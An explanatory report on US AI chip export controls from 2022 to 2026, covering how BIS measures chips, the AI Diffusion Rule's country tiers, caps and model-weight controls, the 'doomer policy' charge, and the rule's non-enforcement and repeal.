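# AI Chip Export Controls, the "Doomer Policy" Charge and the Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

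## What AI chip export controls are and what the dispute is about

AI chip export controls are United States rules that bar companies from sending the most powerful AI processors, and much of the machinery for making them, to China and certain other countries without a government licence. The Biden administration issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and extended them three times before leaving office in January 2025. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, and officials of the second Trump administration say the controls grew out of a movement's fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They call people in this movement "doomers", a pejorative term. Defenders of the controls deny this and say the rules were meant to keep chips with military uses away from a rival power. They can point to the reasons the government published.

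Nvidia first applied the phrase to a single rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was the last and broadest of the Biden series. In September 2025, while the company was fighting a Senate bill that would have given American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips, its spokesperson called the rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" (Tom's Hardware, *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later spoke more generally. When asked what he had learned about Washington, he named no particular rule but said he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C." (Stratechery, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026).

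Nvidia had raised other objections before this one. In January 2025 it called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" and praised earlier governments for leaving the sale of mainstream computers alone. That May, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang called the rule "exactly wrong for America" and made a commercial argument that doesn't depend on where the rule came from. He argued that more customers for American chips mean more developers writing software for them, that better software brings in more customers, and that a country that keeps customers out lets a competitor benefit from this cycle instead.

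The origin of chip controls matters to policy because it bears on what would count as a good reason to keep or drop them. A control meant to prevent a runaway AI has no point for anyone who thinks that danger is imaginary, while one meant to slow the Chinese military should be judged by whether it does. A control's origin can't show whether it works, but it does affect whose advice the next set of officials, who are still writing rules, will trust.

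### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code. High-performance chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5, for example, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter finds the entry for its product, then checks which group the destination is in. The entry and the country group together determine whether the exporter needs a licence, so the same chip may need one for some countries but not others.

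An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets for its licensing officers. Under a "presumption of denial", the officers refuse nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from the first policy to the second. This could open the Chinese market to those chips while keeping them on the control list.

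BIS also publishes an Entity List of companies and institutions that face extra licence requirements, and it forbids some end uses for all customers. Sellers must watch for signs of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not licensed to have them.

Controls only on exports from the United States would achieve little, because factories elsewhere, above all in Taiwan, make most advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States therefore also claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes an AI chip on production lines that include American machines, and a distributor ships it straight to Shenzhen, the shipment needs a licence from BIS even though the chip has never been in the United States. BIS writes each version of the rule for a particular combination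 of goods, destinations, users or uses, so the rule does not cover everything made with American tools.

BIS issued the main chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal force before officials have considered public comments on them. The comments on file are therefore mostly reactions to rules already issued. Whoever persuaded the drafters did so earlier, so evidence of that influence has to come from other sources.

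### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 created the entries for AI chips, for computers containing them, and for the equipment that makes advanced chips. It also added two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and restricted how Americans could help develop or produce certain chips in China.

A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS released two more rules. One covered additional chipmaking equipment. The other changed the technical threshold above which a chip needed a licence. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to the other embargoed countries and to two more country groups, D:1 and D:4, which together include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting round the controls through third countries.

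In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, to the control list. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It set worldwide licensing requirements, sorted countries into tiers, capped quantities, and controlled some model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever has them run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, in a document that also added new controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

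In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restated officials' original reasons for the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It wrote that China could use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind the design and testing of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and violate human rights through mass surveillance. The bureau's April 2024 press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), lists more specific military uses: faster planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

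Those reasons do not include an AI system escaping human control. However, the December 2024 rule does contain a standard concern from writing on AI safety. In justifying the memory controls, BIS wrote that advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD". This fear of an amateur with a biological weapon differs from fear of the People's Liberation Army.

The reasons officials published are also a limited guide to their motives. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lists grounds for a control, including military programmes that pose a threat, the spread of weapons, and human rights. Officials had to argue in those terms whatever else they had in mind, so their stated reasons show what they were ready to defend in public and in law.

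### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number. Since October 2023 it has used total processing performance, or TPP. The idea is to multiply how many operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The regulation's formula for this is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS are trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps a second, and the formula doubles them because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count those as two operations in their published speeds, so multiplying the published speed by the bit length gives the same result.

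Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplied by 8, that gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, about 990 trillion operations, and 990 × 16 comes to almost exactly the same figure. This is why bit length is in the formula at all: a maker cannot change a chip's score much by quoting its speed at a different precision. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. BIS does not count that.)

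Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. Three Nvidia chips compare with that threshold as follows.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 49% |

The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, is just over the threshold. The 2022 rule used the same threshold, 4,800, but covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections but nearly the same processing power. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023, so those versions then needed licences too.

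It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have assembled a forbidden amount of computing power from many small chips that each passed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 moves data to and from memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a good deal for running a finished model, as opposed to training one. The Senate bill that Nvidia attacked in September 2025 included a separate test for memory speed, which Tom's Hardware noted the H20 would have failed.

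TPP can be summed across chips, so it can also measure a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

### The people and organisations

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, except for eleven days in November 2026, when he stepped down and the board then reinstated him (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). He has a great deal of money at stake. In the May 2025 interview, he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion after the Trump administration barred sales of the H20 there. Readers may discount his account of the rules' origins because of this financial interest, but the account could still be right.

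David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive who became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the broadest version of the charge. He had given up that title by September 2026, when *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his views, but *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan made a similar argument in October 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), he wrote of an effective-altruist and AI-safety lobby that was allied with the left and angry at its loss of influence.

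Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and took jobs at AI companies or in AI safety research. The largest donor in this field is Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so most documents relevant to the chip rules use the older name.

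Some of that money goes to policy institutes in Washington. In this report, a "safety-aligned" think tank is one with substantial funding or staff from donors and networks concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, fits the definition. The term describes where a think tank's money and people come from, so an analyst at one may have spent a career studying the Chinese military and have no opinion about superintelligence.

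Both camps are also interested in AI chips. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, comes from chips that few companies can make and that governments can count. People who fear an AI catastrophe therefore see a chance for compute governance, which means using control over chips to monitor, limit or steer AI development, while people who fear China see a way to hold back a rival. Both want to know where the chips are, so their proposals to track them may look the same.

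### Five meanings of "doomer policy"

Saying that a policy came from a movement can mean that the movement supplied the analysis, money, staff or motive for it, or that the policy would not exist without the movement. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim about analysis is that researchers in the movement worked out the ideas that officials then used, such as which machines China could not replace or where to set a technical threshold. One can test this with dates and documents. If a rule shares an unusual feature with a proposal a think tank published a year earlier, that is decent evidence, and an official's statement that he had read the paper is better. But officials can use an idea without sharing the purpose of the people who came up with it. A Pentagon planner, for example, can take a study of chipmaking equipment from an institute that worries about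 rogue AI and use it to slow down Chinese missile design.

Sacks has pressed hardest on funding. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had found that a small group of donors, Open Philanthropy by far the largest, had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy answered that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties acknowledge. This exchange was about public opinion, and the $1 billion covers hundreds of groups, including university labs and blogs. Connecting the money to chip controls would require tracing specific grants to specific work, and that work to a rule. Even that would not show that a donor chose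 the conclusions of a study it paid for.

MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported a post in which Sacks said that Biden's AI staffers went to work at Anthropic, an AI company with many ties to effective altruism, as soon as the administration ended. But a job someone took in 2025 is weak evidence of what they believed when drafting a rule in 2022. Moves from safety-aligned institutions into government would be stronger evidence, if the people who made them helped write the rule.

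Motive is harder to establish, since officials can have several at once and the law gave them reason to state only some. The two fears can also overlap. Milton Mueller, an internet-governance scholar who opposes the controls, argues that the idea of an AI race with China comes from fear of superintelligence, on the reasoning that if an all-powerful machine is coming, America had better build it first. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an early promoter of that thesis and effective altruism as the movement that institutionalised it. If Mueller is right, even a hawk may be acting on a doomer's premise without knowing it. That seems too strong as a general account, because someone can want to deny an adversary better radar and jamming, the uses that BIS named, without believing in superintelligence.

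The strongest claim is that the rules would not exist without the movement. It could be false even if the other four were true, because officials might have adopted the same rules for other reasons. Mueller's essay counts against it, since he writes that Democratic and Republican administrations have pursued this strategy for ten years, a period that includes the first Trump term. The claim can only be tested indirectly, by looking at what the government was already doing before safety-aligned researchers took up chips, what people with no connection to them were proposing, and what a hostile administration chose to keep. The answer may well differ between rules. The October 2022 rule targeted China, while the AI Diffusion Rule applied worldwide and also covered model weights, so proof that the movement was necessary for the second rule would not show that it was necessary for the first.

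## How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted exports based on where a chip was going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided that China's military could use even a small number of advanced chips, so it tried to stop all of them. With the AI Diffusion Rule, it began to limit quantities too, including for countries on good terms with the United States. According to the official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials from several departments spent a year studying how large exports to such countries would affect national security, and concluded that the United States had to restrict any quantity of chips big enough to train the most advanced AI models.

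BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the requirements. Companies therefore never had to comply, and nobody could test predictions about the requirements' benefits or harms.

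### A licence for every destination

The rule began with a worldwide licence requirement for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and for those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips stayed under the older rules. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Brazil needed American permission.

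Without exceptions, this requirement would have made licensing officers review every sale of an AI chip. BIS therefore wrote exceptions, and who could use them depended on which of three groups a country was in. Most commentators call these groups tiers 1, 2 and 3.

The allied group had 18 members besides the United States: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company in the group could buy unlimited chips without a licence if it signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The company's ultimate parent also had to be based in the group, so an Indian firm's data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify.

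Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, faced the tightest restrictions. BIS left its rules for them almost unchanged, keeping its presumption of denial for license applications.

All other countries were in the middle group, which put India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland in the same category as Yemen. Most of the rule's provisions dealt with this group.

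### The caps

BIS gave each middle-group country the same allocation, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so in H100s the cap comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The cap limited the total a country could accumulate, and a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Chips that broke, left the country or had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. BIS would presume approval of licences below the cap and apply a "policy of denial" above it, which is firmer than a presumption of denial. A government could double its country's allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

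*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. The cap was more than six times the total TPP of those chips. But the paper warns that the allowance would look smaller every year, since it works out at about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, and 13,200 of the GB300 after that. Those 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s, but a country's share of the world's computing power would have shrunk as companies elsewhere bought newer chips without a limit.

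Under an exception for small orders, any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year without a licence. These chips did not count towards the national cap.

| Who the limit applied to | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
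| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country after giving assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved "national" data-centre operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Trusted data-centre operators

The last two rows of the table come from a scheme for "validated end users", companies that could import chips without a licence for each shipment once BIS had vetted them. BIS opened the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule later split it in two.

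A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it could place no more than 25% of its total compute outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. For example, an American operator with a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

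That is more than Malaysia's national cap. The easiest way for a middle-group country to get a lot of computing power was therefore to invite in Microsoft, Google or Amazon. On the day the rule was released, Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, described this as a "massive incentive to buy American" in the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and came with a limit that rose each quarter. BIS estimated how large a chip cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models over the next three years, then set the limits to allow clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". Even an approved company therefore could not have caught up with the leading American developers.

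AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, lists 19 numbered conditions for operators. An operator needed an annual outside audit against the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It had to count its chips for BIS twice a year, have no ties to the Chinese military, and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. The text is inconsistent about whether national status required an arrangement between the company's government and Washington. One passage makes this a condition, while another says only that assurances between governments "may be sought".

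### Following one order

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company had ordered servers containing 10,000 H100s in late 2025, to run in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur.

The H100 is far above the 4,800 threshold, so the seller needs either a licence or an exception. Malaysia is not in the allied group. The exception BIS wrote to protect supply chains doesn't apply either, because it covers chips on their way to a factory or warehouse and this buyer means to use them. The remaining exception is for small orders, but this order totals 158 million TPP, nearly six times the limit of 26.9 million. The company can't avoid the limit by splitting the order among several sellers or subsidiaries, because it applies to the ultimate parent company and to all its suppliers together. If the company had wanted only 1,500 chips, it would have signed a certificate and received them without a licence, after the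 seller had notified BIS.

The seller would therefore apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval as long as Malaysia had room under its cap. This order would take a fifth of the cap. If other Malaysian buyers already had licences for 42,000 H100s, only about 7,900 would be left until the end of 2027, and the order wouldn't fit.

The company would then have had three options. The Malaysian government could double the cap by giving assurances. The company could apply for national validated status, which would have allowed it about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 without counting against the cap. It would have had to meet the conditions for that status, and its government might also have had to reach an arrangement with Washington. Or the company could rent time on chips owned by an American operator with universal status. The rule would have let it run finished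 models on rented chips, but it could not have rented enough to train a model above the threshold at which BIS began to control model weights.

### The control on model weights

Until January 2025, the chip rules covered hardware and related software and technology. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some AI models to the control list, under the new entry 4E091. BIS reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. Much of the rest is public or can be imitated, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who steals the weights can copy them without limit and can more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon.

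The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS chose training compute as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The threshold was several times the compute used to train GPT-4. The Carnegie Endowment commentary *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) said no model had yet reached it.

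Applications to export such weights to a company from outside the allied group would have been reviewed under a presumption of denial. American and allied companies that met the security conditions could have stored the weights in their own facilities in most of the world. A second new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. Customers anywhere could still have used a model over the internet, since that does not give them the weights.

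It is worth checking the threshold against the country cap. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If 49,900 of them ran at 40% of that speed, which is a reasonable rate for a large training run, the time needed to reach the threshold would be:

10^26 ÷ (49,900 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

A country could have trained a model at the threshold with the chips its cap allowed, but only by putting them all in one cluster and using them for nothing else. The cap would have kept countries behind the leading developers, who were planning clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, but it would not have kept them below a fixed level of capability.

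Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. The threshold for closed models would also have risen as open ones improved, on the reasoning that nobody needs to steal a model weaker than one they can get for free. The exemption is in tension with the fear of misuse, because terrorists can download open models too. BIS answered that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones and that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also said that exempting them followed its general practice, so the exemption is weak evidence of how seriously officials took the danger.

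### The reasons BIS gave, and what they assume

BIS explained its reasons for the rule in a preamble of about a dozen pages. Some of these reasons would persuade a reader who expects AI only to improve radar and logistics, while others depend on a forecast about models that did not yet exist.

The case for preventing diversion to China doesn't depend on such a forecast. BIS cited reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the rules did not cover. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also worried that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from overseas data centres. If the chips are worth keeping from the Chinese military, it makes sense to close these routes, and a worldwide licence requirement is one way to do that. A cap also helps, because it leaves fewer spare chips for smugglers to buy. But the risk of diversion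 doesn't fully explain why a company with guards, audits and no Chinese suppliers should stay a generation behind. BIS wrote that some risk remains even with a vetted buyer in an allied country, and that it may be greatest for the most advanced models, so the argument also depends partly on how valuable those models are.

Using chips as leverage in negotiations also assumes very little about AI, only that other governments want American chips and can't find equally good ones elsewhere. The model was a deal with the United Arab Emirates, in which the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. The talks took months, and officials wanted standard terms they could offer to everyone. The preamble describes the allocations as encouraging companies to meet security conditions and doesn't call them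 leverage. But a cap that doubles when a government gives assurances is plainly something to bargain with, and Allen, who had talked to officials, called it a "diplomatic carrot".

Keeping the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries can be explained only partly by ordinary industrial policy. BIS tied it to the Export Control Reform Act, which treats American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, and a government might want that leadership in any important industry. But few governments would cap sales to friendly countries for an ordinary industry. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described a "strategy of control", which would confine cutting-edge AI to a small club of allies. Such a strategy is justified only if frontier AI will bring a large military or economic advantage. People can believe that without fearing AI itself. The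 Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, opened its comment on the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by describing AI as the centre of a race with China for military and economic supremacy.

Allen went further and argued that officials had acted because they thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable and flexible as a person, was only a few years away. He pointed to OpenAI's o3 model, which in December 2024 had scored about 85% on a reasoning test on which earlier models had scored about 5%. BIS had already been working on the rule for a year by then, so o3 can't have been why it started, though the result may have made officials more determined to finish. The preamble doesn't use the term "artificial general intelligence" or give a date for human-level AI.

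The rule depends most on beliefs about very capable AI when it addresses the misuse of powerful models. Citing the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, BIS repeated its December 2024 warning about amateurs and weapons of mass destruction. It added that government experts agreed models at the 10^26 threshold would "significantly reduce the barriers" to such activities. A sceptic who expected the next models to be only slightly better than the last would have had little reason to presume denial of licences to export their weights, except to protect American companies from theft.

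The danger BIS described in the rule's preamble comes mostly from people: terrorists, hackers and hostile states. Two sentences go beyond that. One quotes a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which warned that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked adequate protections. The other lists among the rule's benefits that it would allow time for "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. Slowing a technology's spread so that safety work can catch up is a familiar idea in writing on AI risk, but BIS did not include it when it restated its reasons for the 2022 rule. The preamble doesn't mention AI escaping human control. There is more evidence of a fear of catastrophe in this rule than in the earlier controls, but it is a small part of a document mainly about theft, smuggling and China.

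### Objections at the time

Many allies had reason to be offended. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group, including Poland and the three Baltic states, all strong supporters of American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Diplomat (2025) described the rule as creating a "two-tiered world order" and predicted that it might have the opposite of its intended effect. Officials told Allen that to qualify for the allied group, a close ally also needed a record of cooperating on sensitive technology and stopping smugglers. Allen gave Turkey as an example of an ally through which goods had reached Russia, and Singapore as a partner through which they had reached China. This reasoning explains Turkey's place in the middle group better than Portugal's. BIS published its general criteria but not its assessment of each country, so a government that wanted to move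 into the allied group could not learn from the rule what it lacked.

Defenders also replied that the rule would hardly affect most countries, since few planned data centres large enough to reach the cap. The CSIS paper answers that being unlikely to compete successfully is different from being forbidden to try. It also names Malaysia as a country the rule would certainly have affected. Analysts expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken the 7% limit. Malaysia also supports the case for the rule, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity, exactly the kind of access BIS wanted to control.

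The rule's complexity was a problem even for people who supported its aims. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's note to clients, singled out the identical allocation for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and predicted a compliance nightmare for companies and BIS. The uniform cap would have constrained India, with 1.4 billion people, while allowing the Solomon Islands tens of thousands of chips that no legitimate buyer there could use. The CNAS (2025) comment, from the Center for a New American Security, endorsed the rule's security goals but urged officials to fit any revision to what they could implement and enforce.

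The White House (2025) had said the rule would streamline both large and small orders. It would have done so for some buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia, where countries had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023. Allen said governments had complained of long waits for orders of a dozen chips, and under the new rule these small orders would have needed only a certificate. For a Polish or Indian company that had bought chips freely, the rule only added paperwork. The alternative was not simple either. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that controls on one set of countries push smuggling into the next. It said officials who tired of this "whack-a-mole" might return to a simpler version of the three groups.

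Nvidia and Oracle objected most forcefully that buyers who disliked the caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials had considered this for a year and replied that China had almost nothing to sell. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and that China was still smuggling in and stockpiling Western chips for its own use. Allen added that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made most of Huawei's AI chips after Huawei ordered them through shell companies, a route now closed. The best Chinese factory could process only about 20,000 wafers a month at the required level, and phones and laptops also needed that capacity. Allen thought a country that refused the American terms would get no AI chips.

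The officials' answer about Huawei's factories was strong for 2025, and the CSIS paper, which is much more critical of the rule, also concludes that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term. But it warns that countries in the middle group, deliberately held a generation behind, might later pool their efforts and build a modest AI industry, good enough that they would not depend on the United States or China. The rule also gave developers a reason to publish their models, because American export controls covered closed models above the threshold that were trained on American chips, but not open models. China's DeepSeek was already a leading source of open models. The officials' answer doesn't address either possibility, and it would have weakened anyway as Chinese production grew.

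## How the rule was withdrawn, May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a press release with the word "rescission" in its title, told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and promised to repeal it later. A press release can't remove a regulation, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of it on 19 November 2026, in a document mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries.

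### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce published the press release on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The department argued that the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, quotes the department calling the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promising to "maintain global AI dominance".

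Nvidia, Oracle and many people in the middle-group countries had already made these objections. The press release does not mention AI safety, effective altruism or doomers, though it was a good opportunity for senior officials to blame the rule on a movement afraid of AI. The omission is only modest evidence that they did not yet believe this, because the release was short and its audience included foreign governments that wanted to hear that Washington had listened to them. Officials' published reasons are no better a guide to their motives in 2025 than in 2022.

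Commerce did not present the withdrawal as a softer policy on China. On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, all about keeping advanced computing power from Chinese companies or the Chinese military.

One concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS warned that Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of American controls, since their design or manufacture relied on American software or tools. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell or use an item knowing that it was involved in a violation. A company that installed Ascend chips therefore risked American penalties, even in a country with no controls of its own. The strongest objection to the AI Diffusion Rule was that buyers who disliked its caps would turn to China. The administration made the Chinese chips legally risky to use on the same day that it dropped the caps.

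In another document, BIS told exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers would know that much about a customer's model. The remaining document listed warning signs of diversion, such as a buyer that can't show its data centre has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered.

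### The replacement that never appeared

Commerce had also promised a replacement rule. In its regulatory agenda for spring 2025, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for securely exporting American AI technology. The Federal Register listed the project as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", with 67 public comments on file.

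On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations before publication. The rule had been renamed "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS withdrew it two weeks later, and the White House office announced the withdrawal on 13 March, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not carry out the repeal until November, in a rule whose new provisions mostly restrict sales. The streamlined system for approving sales had still not appeared.

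### A rule in force that nobody enforced

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Commerce should have sent its May announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it using a special procedure. Commerce answered that the Act didn't apply. It said the May press release was only the first step towards a repeal and otherwise just told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion.

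GAO agreed that Congress had no repeal to review, because Commerce had not yet repealed anything. But the order not to enforce the rule was complete in itself, and on 12 May 2026 GAO concluded that this non-enforcement policy was also a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. An agency may decide which violations to pursue first, and GAO had earlier found that the Education Department could delay penalties for student borrowers because they still owed the money. Commerce, however, had suspended a whole set of obligations for everyone. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe the order as an internal matter.

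GAO cannot make an agency obey such a decision. Congress could have rejected the policy, but only with President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The decision mattered more to exporters, because it confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case. If a company shipped 10,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud provider in June 2025 without the licence the rule required, a later administration could in principle pursue it until June 2030, after Trump's term ends. The company would reply that it had relied on the government's announcement, and it might well win. Pillsbury nevertheless advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule.

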